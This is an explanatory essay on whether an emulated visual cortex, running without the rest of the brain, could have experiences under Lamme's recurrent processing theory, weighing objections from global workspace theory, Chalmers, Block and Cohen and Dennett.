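# Could an emulated visual cortex, run on its own, have experiences? Recurrent processing theory and partial brain emulations

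## What recurrent processing theory says and what a partial brain emulation is

A partial brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the causal workings of one part of a brain. Suppose researchers run an emulation of the visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that handles sight. They feed it photographs and record how its artificial neurons respond. The emulation has no frontal cortex or language system, so it could not describe a photograph or remember it a minute later.

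Whether such a model could have visual experiences depends heavily on which theory of consciousness is right. Recurrent processing theory, developed by the neuroscientist Victor Lamme of the University of Amsterdam, is one of the more favourable to the idea. Lamme proposes that a visual experience arises when visual areas of the cortex exchange signals back and forth, whether or not the areas responsible for attention, memory and speech take part. The visual areas emulated in the laboratory could exchange signals in this way. If Lamme is right, and if his proposal applies to computers as well as living tissue, the emulation might have experiences when shown the photographs, though nobody could learn about them by asking it.

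### Visual areas and their connections

Signals from the eye pass through a relay in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and reach the cortex at the primary visual cortex, or V1. From V1 they travel to V2 and V3, then to more specialised areas such as V4 and V5 (also called the middle temporal area, or MT). Anatomists treat these areas as a hierarchy with V1 at the bottom. The numbered areas are the best known, but Lamme counts about 30 to 40 visual areas in his contribution to *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (2025), by Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, in which defenders of five theories each present their own.

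A neuron in one of these areas responds only when certain features appear in a limited patch of the visual field, called its receptive field. For a V1 neuron, the patch is about one degree across, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length, and the feature is typically a line or edge at a particular slant, often moving in a particular direction. Lamme explains in the *Integration* section of *The Crack of Dawn* (2015) that many V4 neurons respond to combinations of colour and shape, and many V5 neurons to combinations of motion and depth. Further up, in the temporal lobe, some neurons respond selectively to faces.

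Feedforward connections run from lower areas to higher ones and converge to build complicated preferences out of simple ones. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who discovered that V1 neurons prefer slanted lines, saw that a neuron could acquire this preference by pooling signals from retinal cells that lie in a row. Feedback connections run from higher areas to lower ones, and horizontal connections stay within a single area. In V1, horizontal connections selectively link neurons that prefer a similar slant, most strongly when the neurons sit close together or their receptive fields line up end to end. Signals travel at about 3.5 metres per second along feedforward and feedback connections, and about ten times more slowly along horizontal ones.

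Lamme and Pieter Roelfsema used these differences to divide vision into two phases in *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing* (2000). The feedforward sweep is the first one-way pass of signals from V1 through the higher areas. Recurrent processing follows, when feedback and horizontal connections bring signals to neurons that have already responded and change how they respond.

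### The four stages

Lamme now sorts visual processing into four stages by combining two distinctions. One is depth, or how far signals get from V1 towards the frontal cortex, and the other is whether they travel only one way or back and forth.

| Stage | Path of the signals | Approximate time after the image appears | Status according to Lamme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow feedforward | One way, through the visual areas | Up to 100 milliseconds | Unconscious |
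| Deep feedforward | One way, on into frontal areas that prepare actions | Around 200 milliseconds | Unconscious |
| Local recurrence | Back and forth, within and between visual areas | From 100 to 200 milliseconds | Conscious experience |
| Global recurrence | Back and forth, between visual areas and frontal and parietal areas | Later | Experience that the person can also report |

The times are approximate and differ between Lamme's papers. In *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006), he gives about 10 milliseconds for each level of the hierarchy and 100 to 150 milliseconds for the sweep to cross the whole brain, including the motor areas. In his 2025 account, the frontal motor areas join in at about 200 milliseconds. The stages also overlap, since local recurrence begins in the visual cortex at around the time the sweep reaches the frontal cortex.

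The stages are easier to follow with an image that Lamme has used throughout his career, a field of short slanted lines with one square patch where the lines slant the opposite way. The square is no brighter than its surroundings and has no outline, yet people immediately see it as a surface lying on top of a background. In *The neurophysiology of figure-ground segregation in primary visual cortex* (1995), Lamme reported recordings from V1 in monkeys viewing images of this kind. Because a V1 neuron's receptive field is small, the experimenter can place exactly the same lines in front of it twice, once as part of the square and once as part of the background. Within one degree of the visual field, the two cases are identical.

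About 40 milliseconds after the image appears, the V1 neuron responds to the slant of its lines. This is shallow feedforward processing, and the response is equally strong whether the lines belong to the square or the background.

The feedforward sweep meanwhile continues up the hierarchy, and if it reaches the frontal motor areas, it can begin to prepare an action. In some of these experiments, Lamme's group trained monkeys to look towards the square, so the action would be an eye movement. But on Lamme's account, grouping separate lines into a surface requires recurrent signals, so the sweep alone registers the slants of the many lines but not the square.

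The grouping comes with local recurrence. *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing*, which describes the monkey recordings, reports that the same V1 neurons begin to respond to the boundaries of the square about 40 milliseconds after they respond to slant, and to the square as distinct from the background about 40 milliseconds after that. From roughly 100 milliseconds on, a neuron fires more strongly if its lines belong to the square, although nothing inside its receptive field has changed. Neuroscientists call this contextual modulation. The extra activity appears first and most strongly along the edges of the square, then fills in the middle.

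Different connections appear to produce the edges and the filling-in. After Lamme and colleagues removed much of the visual cortex surrounding V1 and V2 in a monkey, V1 still marked the edge, but the filling-in was gone. So the edge must come from horizontal connections inside V1 or from exchanges with V2, while the filling-in needs feedback from higher areas. Roelfsema and colleagues built a network of model neurons in which horizontal connections inhibit neighbours, making a change of slant stand out, and excitatory feedback then raises the activity of everything inside the edge.

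In global recurrence, the exchange spreads to the frontal and parietal cortex. The monkey can then use the output of its visual cortex to choose where to look, and a person can keep the square in mind or say "I saw a square". Lamme argues in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* (2020) that this adds nothing to the visual processing itself, because the square is already complete when attention, working memory, decision and report operate on it. Only stimuli that attract attention reach global recurrence. An unattended square would reach only local recurrence, as would any image in an emulated visual cortex with nothing attached to it.

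### Phenomenal consciousness and access

"Conscious" can refer to phenomenal consciousness or to access. Phenomenal consciousness, called "experience" below, is what it is like to be in a mental state, such as seeing a colour or being in pain. Access is the availability of information for reasoning, memory, report and the control of action. The review *Consciousness in the Brain* draws a similar distinction but warns that researchers have not agreed on the definitions.

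Lamme illustrates phenomenal consciousness by comparing a digital camera with a night guard. Both can find a face in a scene, put a frame around it and write the person's name underneath, but the guard also sees the face, and Lamme assumes the camera does not. In *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018), he describes the difference between phenomenal consciousness and access as the difference between seeing and knowing that you see.

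Lamme assigns phenomenal consciousness to local recurrence and access to global recurrence. On his account, a monkey or a person sees a square once loops within the visual cortex have combined the lines into one. The later spread to frontal areas lets them know that they see it and report it. Lamme words his central claim cautiously, saying that local recurrence "might already be sufficient" for an experience. Other theorists dispute this claim.

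Global workspace theory, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene defends in the paper by Mudrik and colleagues, puts the line between local and global recurrence instead. The workspace is a network of neurons with long-distance connections across the parietal and prefrontal cortex. When a piece of information sets off a sudden, self-amplifying burst of activity in this network, which Dehaene calls ignition, the network broadcasts the information to the rest of the brain and keeps it available for a tenth of a second or more. Dehaene holds that this general availability is consciousness. On his view, a square that V1 and V4 represent through local recurrence, without ignition, is at most preconscious, meaning that it is held in a sensory buffer and could become conscious if the workspace took it up.

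This disagreement is only partly about words. Dehaene means his theory to cover phenomenology (what a person experiences at a given moment) as well as access. So Lamme thinks there is an experience of the unattended square, while Dehaene thinks there is none. Dehaene also says that information in a nervous system must remain nonconscious if the neurons carrying it have no working connection to the workspace, and he gives the brainstem as an example. The laboratory's visual cortex would also meet this condition, because it has no workspace to connect to.

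### Emulations, isolated emulations and islands of awareness

People often use "simulation" for any computer model of a process, so a narrower phrase, "simulation of outputs", is useful for models that only match results. For example, a program that simulates the visual system's output might locate the textured square correctly every time by computing the average slant in each part of the image, with nothing inside it that corresponds to V1 or to feedback.

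An emulation has parts that stand for parts of the brain and affect one another in the way the originals do. Model V1 neurons in an emulated visual cortex would respond first to slant, then to the boundary, then to the whole square, because signals reached them along model horizontal and feedback connections. Researchers could check this by cutting the feedback from the model's higher areas, which should make the filling-in disappear but leave the boundary, as happened in the monkey. The definition doesn't specify how detailed the copy has to be, so one emulation might track the chemistry of each synapse while another treats whole groups of neurons as units.

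A whole-brain emulation covers every part of the brain, including the frontal cortex, the language areas and the structures beneath the cortex. With a robot body or even a text channel, it could talk about what it saw. A partial emulation covers only part of the brain. One that joined an emulated visual cortex to an emulated frontal cortex might well still be able to use and report what the visual areas produce. The laboratory's model is an isolated emulation, meaning a partial emulation of sensory cortex with no emulated frontal cortex or other system that could use or report its states.

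The researchers' instruments do not count as such a system. With enough recordings of the model V1 neurons, the researchers could probably work out that there is a square on the left of the image. But then the researchers, rather than any part of the model, would have that information and use it.

An isolated emulation is similar, but not identical, to what the philosopher Tim Bayne and the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini call an island of awareness. Their paper *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020) defines an island as a conscious stream or system that is not shaped by sensory input from the world or the body and cannot express itself through movement. Their candidates include a brain removed from the skull and kept supplied with oxygen, and brain-like tissue grown from stem cells.

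The laboratory's emulation doesn't meet the first condition while it is receiving photographs, because they shape what happens inside it. Bayne and colleagues would call it only partially disconnected, since it still has input but no output. People with the most severe form of locked-in syndrome are in a similar position. A brainstem injury has left them unable to move even their eyes, but they can still hear. They can presumably also think about what they hear, whereas an isolated emulation also lacks the systems needed for thinking. An island of awareness might have those systems. For example, a whole brain kept outside the skull would include its frontal lobes, and might be able to reflect on its experiences at length without any way to communicate them.

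An island of awareness is also conscious by definition, while "isolated emulation" describes only how a model is built and connected. If the researchers stopped showing the emulated cortex photographs and let it run on its own background activity, it would have no sensory input and no means of expression. It would be an island of awareness if it were conscious.

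## The argument for experience in an isolated visual cortex, and what "sufficient" means

The case for thinking that an isolated emulation could have experiences has three premises:

1. Local recurrence in sensory cortex is sufficient for experience.
2. Local recurrence can occur in sensory cortex when the rest of the brain is absent.
3. A computer emulation that preserves local recurrence also preserves whatever it is about local recurrence that matters for experience.

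If all three are true, an isolated emulation of sensory cortex could have experiences.

Premise 1 is the central claim of Lamme's theory. There would be reason to doubt it if experience required access, or if it implied that absurdly small networks are conscious because they contain a loop. Premise 2 is a physiological claim, and the relevant observations come from living cortex that surgeons or experimenters have cut off from the rest of the brain. Premise 3 depends on whether experience requires living tissue, and on how closely the loops in an actual model resemble those in the cortex. Premise 3 fits Lamme's view, since he classes his theory as functionalist, meaning that experience depends on what the loops do rather than what they are made of.

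The argument also works only if "sufficient" means the same thing throughout. Turning the key is sufficient to start a car that has fuel and a charged battery, but not if someone has removed the ignition from the car. Similarly, local recurrence might be sufficient for an experience in an otherwise normal brain, but not in a visual cortex with nothing around it. Premise 1 would then be true in one sense, but the conclusion wouldn't follow.

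### What independence from access leaves open

Lamme's claim that local recurrence "might already be sufficient" for an experience puts him at odds with workspace theorists such as Dehaene, and with higher-order theorists, who think that a person must represent their own visual state as well as the thing they see. In his contribution to the paper by Mudrik and colleagues, he rejects both views and describes local recurrence as "independent of attention, access and report".

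An experiment by Lamme's group inspired this view. The researchers rewarded monkeys for looking towards a textured figure, like the square described earlier, and for keeping their eyes still when there was no figure. As the philosopher Ned Block (2005) explains in *Two neural correlates of consciousness*, when the figure was easy to see and few trials lacked one, the extra V1 activity almost perfectly matched whether the monkey looked. The researchers then either made the figure fainter, by cutting its line segments from 16 pixels to 4, or left it out of half the trials, which made the monkeys more reluctant to respond. In both cases, the extra activity was equally strong on average whether or not the monkey looked at the figure. So the activity seems to reflect a stage between the arrival of the image and the decision to report it.

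Lamme's evidence about attention comes from Johannes Fahrenfort's work with Kanizsa figures, in which notched shapes make people see a surface whose edges aren't drawn. Fahrenfort could detect the illusory surface in the activity of the visual cortex. The signal persisted during the attentional blink, when people miss an image because an earlier one still occupies their attention, but a mask (a second image that stops people from seeing the first) disrupted it. Masks interfere with recurrent processing, so Lamme would expect this pattern if recurrence produces the surface without help from attention.

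Other experiments connect experience to loops by interrupting them. Block describes one by Pascual-Leone and Walsh, who used magnetic pulses to stimulate the cortex through the skull. A pulse over V5 makes people see a brief, moving flash of light. When the researchers followed it 5 to 45 milliseconds later with a pulse over V1, all their volunteers said the flash was mostly stationary. The delay fits the time signals take to pass between V5 and V1, so the later pulse probably interrupted a loop between the two areas.

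This is good evidence that the loop is necessary for seeing the motion. It doesn't show that the loop is enough by itself, because the rest of each volunteer's brain was working normally. Lamme's group separated recurrence from report, and Fahrenfort separated it from attention, but their subjects also had whole brains. Their results count against the idea that recurrence needs access, but recurrence could still depend on something else.

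The extra V1 activity disappears when researchers anaesthetise the monkeys, although the V1 neurons still respond to the slant of the lines. So the loops that mark out the figure can operate without a report from the monkey, but they need some feature of the waking brain. An emulated visual cortex would need that feature too, or a substitute for it.

Some researchers doubt premise 1 even for whole brains. Dehaene cites an experiment in which Roelfsema's team recorded from V1, V4 and the prefrontal cortex while monkeys looked for a faint dot. The visual areas were strongly active both when the monkeys reported the dot and when they missed it. The prefrontal neurons ignited whenever the monkeys reported a dot, even when there was none. Dehaene concludes that the visual areas cannot be the basis of conscious perception.

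The philosopher Benjamin Kozuch disagrees in *A new low*. He counts the dot experiment among several studies in which the visual cortex was much less active when the subject missed the stimulus, and he suggests that the loops never formed on those trials. In one of these studies, words hidden by a mask produced only 19 percent as much activity as visible words did in the visual areas beyond V1, and 9 percent as much in the fusiform cortex, on the underside of the temporal lobe. Differences that large make Kozuch's explanation plausible. But overall activity is an indirect measure of recurrence, and a fairer test of Lamme's claim would measure directly whether signals had gone back and forth.

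### Core and total neural basis

The philosopher David Chalmers (2000), in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, examined what neuroscientists mean when they call activity in a brain area sufficient for an experience. They often propose quite small areas, such as the inferior temporal cortex, which contains neurons that respond to particular objects and faces. But almost nobody believes that if someone cut out this area, put it in a jar and made its neurons fire in the right pattern, there would be an experience of a face. So researchers who call the area sufficient must be assuming that the rest of the brain is there.

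Chalmers therefore distinguishes a total neural correlate from a core one, adapting Sydney Shoemaker's distinction for mental states in general. The total correlate includes every physical process that the experience requires, so the laws of nature guarantee the experience wherever the total correlate occurs. The core correlate is the smaller part whose states match the person's experiences while the rest of the brain works normally. Chalmers defines a neural correlate as the smallest system whose states are sufficient for the matching experiences "under conditions C". These conditions allow strange images and limited electrical or magnetic stimulation of the brain, but not injuries or other changes to the brain's structure.

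An isolated visual cortex falls outside conditions C, so if Lamme's claim is about the core, it could be correct even if such a cortex had no experiences. Chalmers thinks we should expect the neural correlate of an experience to depend on the architecture of the brain around it. For example, an area might support experience because it makes information available to the rest of the brain. Cutting its outgoing connections would then end the experience but leave the activity inside the area much the same. Lamme would reject this example because it makes access essential to experience, but the surrounding brain might contribute in some other way that he has no reason to deny.

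Block applies the same distinction to recurrent loops, using the experience of motion as his example. V5 is active when people watch something move, when a stationary pattern seems to drift after they have stared at a moving one, and even when they look at a photograph of a discus thrower in mid-throw. People with damage to this region on both sides of the brain can no longer see motion. Block concludes that loops between V5 and lower visual areas probably make an experience one of motion rather than of red or a face. These loops are the core neural basis of the experience. The total neural basis is everything in the brain that is together sufficient for the experience, and the enabling conditions are what must be added to the core to make up that total.

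Block is also one of the best-known defenders of experience without access. He argues that a loop between V5 and V1 could underlie an experience of motion even if the loop lost the competition to enter the global workspace and the person couldn't report the experience. He calls such loops "sufficient for an experiential content", but says in the same paper that no one would think the loop sufficient "all by itself in a bottle".

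The two statements are consistent because the first applies only to recurrent activity "in the context of other brain areas functioning normally". Block adds that nobody knows exactly which other areas are required. So "sufficient" means that the core is enough to determine what the person experiences given the rest of the brain, which is missing in the bottle.

Block repeats the point about the fusiform face area, a patch of cortex, in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*. If an experimenter shows a face to one eye and a house to the other, people see the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again. The fusiform face area becomes active each time they see the face, though the pictures don't change. But Block says he has never heard anyone claim that this area, kept alive in a bottle, would produce an experience of a face or any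 experience at all. He cites Nancy Kanwisher, whose group did much of the research on the area.

These remarks may be only weak evidence against experience in an isolated emulation. Block and Chalmers are reporting what almost everyone in the field assumes, and nobody has done the experiment. Their examples are also much smaller. Block's bottles hold one or two visual areas, and Chalmers's jar holds one region of the temporal lobe, while a full emulation of the visual cortex might include all 30 or 40 visual areas. Someone could reasonably be confident that V5 and V1 need other areas to produce experience and still be unsure whether any of those areas have to be outside the visual system.

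### What could be removed from a normal brain

Block suggests finding the total neural basis of an experience by asking what could be removed from a normal brain while leaving the experience intact. Anything that could be removed is not required for the experience.

Some removals are easy to judge. People with profound global aphasia can no longer produce or understand language, but they can clearly see and feel pain, and they can show others what they want. So vision doesn't require language. People who lose V5 on both sides, however, lose the experience of motion.

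Block himself proposes that the areas responsible for access could also be removed, and that more or less the same experience would remain. This is much harder to check, since nobody could ask the subject afterwards. Nakamura and Mishkin removed most of the non-visual cortex on one side in monkeys, but even these animals provide only indirect evidence.

Even if Block is right about access, isolating the visual cortex would also mean removing the thalamus, the brainstem and the rest of the cortex. Block thinks at least some of these may be necessary for experience. He reviews evidence that all experiences share a single background, which involves connections between the cortex and the upper brainstem, including the thalamus. He finds the most convincing evidence to be that different general anaesthetics seem to share one effect, disabling connections to the thalamus.

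Block also mentions the neuroscientist Björn Merker's evidence that children born with almost no cortex are conscious, even if their experiences have little or no specific content. In Block's terms, these children have the background but very little that could be a core. An isolated visual cortex would have an elaborate core for shapes, colours and motion, but no background. Merker's evidence, if it holds up, suggests that the structures beneath the cortex do more than keep the cortex running, but it doesn't show that a cortex without them would have no experiences.

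Other proposals would add cortical areas to the background. Kanwisher and the neuroscientist Daniel Pollen think that perceptual experience requires areas that bind features in space and time. Antonio Damasio and Pollen argue that all experience requires a sense of self, which depends partly on the posterior parietal lobe. This requirement would be a serious obstacle for an isolated emulation, because a model of the visual areas has no obvious source for a sense of self. Binding is less of a problem for Lamme, who thinks that loops within the visual cortex already bind features into a single percept.

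### Kozuch's added conditions

Kozuch states the theory more carefully than Lamme usually does. In his version, recurrent loops in the visual cortex are sufficient for visual consciousness only if certain background conditions hold, which he says probably include some kinds of brainstem activity. He then asks readers to assume this qualification instead of repeating it. That is convenient when writing about people and monkeys, whose brainstems are normally working, but an isolated emulation has no brainstem unless someone adds one.

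He also limits the theory to simpler visual content, such as brightness, hue, shape and motion, and says that loops must represent this content "in the right way". He explains part of what he means by this in his reply to an objection by the philosopher Matthias Michel and the neuroscientist Adrien Doerig. They describe experiments with verniers, pairs of vertical bars set one above the other with a slight sideways offset. People shown a vernier offset to the left for 30 milliseconds and then one offset to the right for another 30 report a single vernier that is almost straight. But a magnetic pulse over the visual cortex can change which offset dominates, even 370 milliseconds after the verniers first appear. Michel and Doerig infer that the visual cortex keeps separate representations of the two verniers for all this time, which is long enough for recurrent processing, though the person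 never sees either one individually.

Kozuch replies that the two verniers compete and suppress each other, so the visual cortex contains unsettled information about both without a finished representation of either. He adds two conditions to the theory to exclude such cases. The information must be actionable, meaning other parts of the same cognitive system can use it as a sign of something in the environment. It must also be stable, meaning it would remain actionable through small disturbances.

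These conditions might rule out an isolated emulation, depending on what counts as another part of the system. If the information has to be usable in planning or memory, the emulation fails, because it doesn't include those systems. But V4 could use a signal from V1 as a sign of an edge at some location, and perhaps that is enough. Kozuch doesn't settle this. The physical signs he proposes for stability and actionability, such as synchronised firing and groups of neurons settling into a steady pattern, could all occur inside a visual cortex. He also allows that stability might guarantee actionability. If it does, a well-built emulation with nothing attached could meet both conditions, although it would still lack the activity in the brainstem.

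### Replaceable and constitutive backgrounds

If the visual cortex does need a background, whether an isolated emulation could have experiences depends on what that background does. Bayne and colleagues distinguish two ways structures beneath the cortex might enable consciousness.

One possibility is that they are causal enabling conditions, which put the cortex into the right state but have no further part in the experience. Bayne and colleagues compare this to lightning that starts a forest fire, which a burning cigarette could also have started. Similarly, electrical or chemical stimulation might replace the brainstem, and the cortex might then be conscious without it.

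The alternative is that these structures are constitutive, meaning that their activity is part of the neural basis of the experience. That activity may not determine whether the person sees a square or a face, but without it there is no experience of any kind. Stimulating the cortex from outside wouldn't produce experience, because part of its neural basis would still be missing. On this view, a disconnected hemisphere of cortex couldn't be an island of awareness, but a whole brain outside the skull could be one if the cortex and the structures beneath it were working together.

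Block makes a similar distinction with bananas. Certain molecules are ingredients of a banana, whereas air and light are only causally necessary for it to exist. He puts blood flow to the brain in the same category as air and light. He thinks activity in the upper brainstem is much more plausibly constitutive, meaning that it is part of what it is to be conscious.

The claim that local recurrence is sufficient for experience therefore has three readings. The table shows what each would imply for three versions of the emulated visual cortex, assuming that premises 2 and 3 are true. The middle column is a test rig, in which researchers supply the emulated cortex with artificial inputs and background activity. In the last column, they also emulate the structures beneath the cortex.

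| Reading of "sufficient" | Emulated visual cortex alone | With artificial background activity | With an emulated thalamus and brainstem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No background needed | Experience | Experience | Experience |
| Replaceable background | No experience | Experience, if the artificial activity has the right effects | Experience |
| Constitutive background | No experience | No experience | Experience, if nothing else is part of the basis |

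If no background is needed, premise 1 is true without qualification, and any emulation with the right loops has experiences. This reading favours the argument most, but it also has the most surprising consequences. Block's bottled V5 and V1 would have an experience of motion, and the reading itself doesn't rule out experiences in a much smaller loop.

If the background is replaceable, the argument succeeds only for an emulation that has a good enough replacement. Where the premises should mention the background depends on what it normally contributes. If it only allows the loops to form, premise 1 can stay as it is, because any cortex that produced the loops would have experiences, and the need for a background becomes part of premise 2. The results from anaesthetised monkeys fit this possibility, since the background and the loops were lost together. But the background might also adjust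 how excitable the neurons are, or put the cortex into some other state that experience requires. Researchers could then see intact loops in an emulation that had no experiences, and premise 1 would need an extra clause about the state of the cortex.

Builders of a test rig have reason to replace the background regardless of their views on consciousness. Cortex that has lost its usual input tends to fall into slow, sleep-like activity, and a model that did the same would be of little use for studying waking vision. So they would probably feed the model neurons a steady stream of artificial signals in place of the missing ones. If the background is replaceable, adding these signals might be what makes the emulation conscious.

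If the background is constitutive, premise 1 is false for a visual cortex by itself. Making the visual areas more detailed, or the artificial signals more realistic, would not change that. Researchers would also have to emulate the structures that supply the background and connect them to the cortex in the usual way. The emulation could still be isolated, as long as those structures only supplied the background and did not use the visual signals, for example to steer a pair of eyes.

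Lamme doesn't make clear which reading he has in mind. When he says that local recurrence might be sufficient, he is arguing that experience doesn't also need frontal areas or a higher-order representation, and he could be right about that on any of the three readings. The evidence from anaesthesia doesn't distinguish the replaceable reading from the constitutive one. Disabling connections to the thalamus would end experience whether the thalamus puts the cortex into the right state or is itself part of the basis of experience.

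Better evidence could come from a person whose frontal cortex still worked. Suppose doctors could replace the activity of some structure beneath the cortex with artificial stimulation. If the patient said everything looked the same as before, that structure would be replaceable, at least for vision. If the patient reported seeing nothing even though the visual cortex behaved normally, the structure would look more like part of the basis of visual experience, although the stimulation might have missed some important effect.

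The answer may differ between structures. Bayne and colleagues suggest that the brainstem's arousal systems and the nuclei along the midline of the thalamus might be causal, because they adjust how excitable the cortex is. The higher-order nuclei of the thalamus and the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons beneath the cortex, might be constitutive, because they connect distant cortical areas. In that case, artificial signals could replace the arousal systems, but an emulated visual cortex would have no experiences until researchers added working models of the higher-order nuclei and the claustrum.

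## Whether there can be experience that nothing can access or report

If an isolated emulation had experiences, nothing in it could use or report them. In *Consciousness cannot be separated from function* (2011), the psychologist Michael Cohen and the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that theories allowing such experiences are unscientific. Their argument relies on a thought experiment about colour vision that they call the perfect experiment.

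### The perfect experiment

Cohen and Dennett imagine surgeons who isolate the parts of a patient's visual cortex that represent colour, including V4. These areas still receive their usual input and respond to it as before, but can no longer send signals to higher areas. The surgeons leave the areas for shape, motion, brightness and object recognition fully connected. Cohen and Dennett admit that nobody could make such a clean cut.

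The surgeons then show the patient a red apple. The colour areas respond to the red, and the patient recognises the apple from its shape but says it has no colour. The patient may know the theories and accept that the colour areas are active, while insisting, "I'm just not having any experience of color whatsoever". If red used to make the patient tense, it no longer does, because the operation has prevented every use of the colour information, and Cohen and Dennett count becoming tense as one of those uses.

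On Lamme's theory, as Cohen and Dennett understand it, the patient still experiences red but cannot access the experience. The patient meets every functional test for not experiencing colour, so they ask what could count against the theory if this result does not. Nothing could confirm the theory either. Researchers linked recurrence to experience by relying on reports, which are products of attention, memory and language. Without reports, they would have to pick a type of brain activity and declare it conscious, even though local recurrence might be just another kind of unconscious processing.

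Whether Lamme's theory implies an experience of red depends on which connections the surgeons cut. *In Situ Representations and Access Consciousness in Neural Blackboard or Workspace Architectures* retells the thought experiment with a colour area that cannot send output to any other area, including feedback to V1 or V2. The loops between areas would then be gone, and Lamme could agree with the patient that there is no experience of red. To test his theory, the surgeons would have to spare the feedback connections from V4. But V4 could then influence V1, which still sends signals to the areas for shape and motion, so some information about colour might leak out. An isolated emulation of the whole visual cortex avoids this problem because it contains all the loops between visual areas.

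Cohen and Dennett also consider whether the colour area might have an experience of its own, separate from the patient's. If someone connected the area to a loudspeaker, they think it still wouldn't report colour, because it has no means of selecting a thought, deciding how to describe it and carrying out the decision. With a more sophisticated device that could do these things, it probably would. But Cohen and Dennett say these reports wouldn't reveal an experience the area had all along, because the colour information would have become conscious only when the device made it available to a broader system.

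They are right that we could learn nothing from a silent loudspeaker, since it would be silent whether or not the area had experiences. Their account of the better device is less convincing, because Lamme could say that the device let the area report an experience it was already having, and the reports would be the same whether or not he was right.

Cohen and Dennett don't think experience requires behaviour. They count a completely locked-in person as conscious because the person can still attend to sounds and remember them, and could act on them if not paralysed. An isolated visual cortex has no systems for doing any of this, so it couldn't choose an action even if it had working muscles.

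### An emulation whose every state can be read

An emulated visual cortex would give researchers far more information than the surgeons have. They could record every model neuron, confirm that feedback was travelling from V4 to V1, and work out that the apple was red. They could also save the model's state, attach an emulated frontal cortex, and show the model the same apple with and without the frontal cortex.

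These measurements would show whether the loops were present, but not whether there was an experience. *Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel, 2021) describes testing a theory of consciousness by comparing the experience it predicts from a system's internal states with the experience researchers infer from the system's reports or behaviour. A mismatch falsifies the theory. For an isolated emulation, the prediction could be extremely detailed, but there would be no reports or behaviour to compare it with.

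Kleiner and Hoel also find a problem in systems that do give reports. If a theory's predictions and a system's reports can vary independently, someone could change the system's internal workings while keeping its reports the same. The theory would then predict a different experience while the reports would still indicate the old one, which would falsify the theory. But if the predictions depend entirely on the reports, no test could falsify the theory. This unfalsifiability is a problem for anyone who defines experience by what a system can report, not only for Lamme.

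The emulation also differs from the perfect experiment because it has no patient to deny seeing red. The patient's denial comes from the parts of the brain that still control speech, so it may be unreliable evidence of what happens elsewhere in the brain. Lamme makes a similar point about split-brain patients, whose hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. These patients can deny seeing a picture that they can still draw. But the hemisphere that guides the drawing has its own access to the picture, so the example is better evidence for experience without speech than for experience without access.

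Attaching the emulated frontal cortex would produce reports, but it would also change the system. Suppose the visual areas behaved exactly the same with and without it. Lamme could argue that the simplest explanation is that the same experience occurred both times. Cohen and Dennett would reply that it occurred only when the frontal cortex was attached. Reading every state of both models wouldn't settle who was right.

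### Replies to Cohen and Dennett

Johannes Fahrenfort and Lamme replied in *A true science of consciousness explains phenomenology* (2012), whose title is their basic position. Lamme argues this more fully in the debate published by Mudrik and colleagues. He starts with what a theory of vision has to explain, such as why we see a unified scene and why an illusion persists after we learn that it is one. Lamme thinks that loops in the visual cortex explain how features become a unified scene, and that global broadcasting doesn't. If broadcasting did combine everything into a whole, he argues, knowledge of an illusion should be able to correct what we see. He would therefore choose the theory that explains the most, and accept what it implies about experiences that nobody can report.

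Dehaene thinks a theory of consciousness has to explain why some of the brain's organisation of a scene is conscious and some is not, but doesn't have to explain how the brain organises the scene. This is a serious objection, because the loops could explain how a square stands out from its background without explaining why there is an experience of it. Lamme accepts that it will be hard to persuade his colleagues that people consciously see things they deny seeing. He compares this with quantum physics, where scientists accepted counterintuitive claims because of the evidence. Stephen Fleming, who defends higher-order theories in the same debate, replies that a counterintuitive theory of consciousness may no longer be about the thing we wanted to explain.

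Block points out that some electrons are so far away that no signal from them could ever reach us, yet the electrons we can observe give us good evidence about them. He sees no reason why consciousness should be different. He also notes that two computers can give the same outputs while running different algorithms, so a theory of computers based only on their outputs would fail. He argues that no evidence is privileged and that we should adopt the simplest theory that fits all of it, including evidence about what happens inside the brain.

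The comparison with electrons shows that a theory can be scientific even if some of its consequences are unobservable. But physicists have no reason to think that being far away changes what an electron is. Every observed case of conscious experience involves access, and according to several major theories, access is what makes the experience conscious. Removing access may therefore matter much more than moving an electron out of range.

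The same difficulty affects a proposal in *The measurement of consciousness* (2014). The paper recommends assuming that there are no hidden experiences during experiments on the neural correlates of consciousness, then using the results to make predictions about infants, animals and people with brain damage. This seems a reasonable way to begin, but if the clear examples of experience always include both local recurrence and access, the experiments won't show which of the two to look for in an isolated visual cortex.

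The philosopher Ian Phillips calls this the methodological puzzle, but in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness* (2018) he argues that Cohen and Dennett claim too much. On the hypothesis that experience requires cognitive access, a conscious state's content must be directly available for many tasks, such as reasoning, reporting and choosing actions. Someone could reject this hypothesis and still think that every experience has some function, since an experience might affect a person's emotions or become available only after further processing. Phillips concludes that Cohen and Dennett have shown at most that experience without any function is outside the scope of science. He adds that it is equally unclear how anyone could confirm that experience requires access.

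This reply is weaker for an isolated emulation than for an ordinary brain, because the emulation has no emotions to affect and no later processing that could make its states available for thought. Its loops do group lines and separate figures from their backgrounds, and Lamme would say these functions are enough. But Cohen and Dennett mean functions such as attention, memory and decision-making, which the emulation lacks.

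A similar gap affects most of the experimental evidence. Phillips describes three categories that Dehaene and Lionel Naccache use for information in the brain: information the workspace can never access, information it could access if the person attended to it, and information it is using now. Block claims that information a person could access, but isn't accessing, can be conscious. Everything in an isolated emulation would be permanently inaccessible. Even if the experiments below proved Block right, extending his conclusion to the emulation would require a further argument.

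### Evidence for experience without access

When Lamme's group made textured figures fainter or omitted them from more trials, the extra activity in V1 no longer predicted whether monkeys would look at them. But when every trial had a figure, this activity matched the monkeys' responses again, even with the faintest figures. Block explains this using signal detection theory, which separates how strongly a subject perceives something from how much evidence the subject requires before reporting it. On his view, the monkeys sometimes saw the figure but were too cautious to respond.

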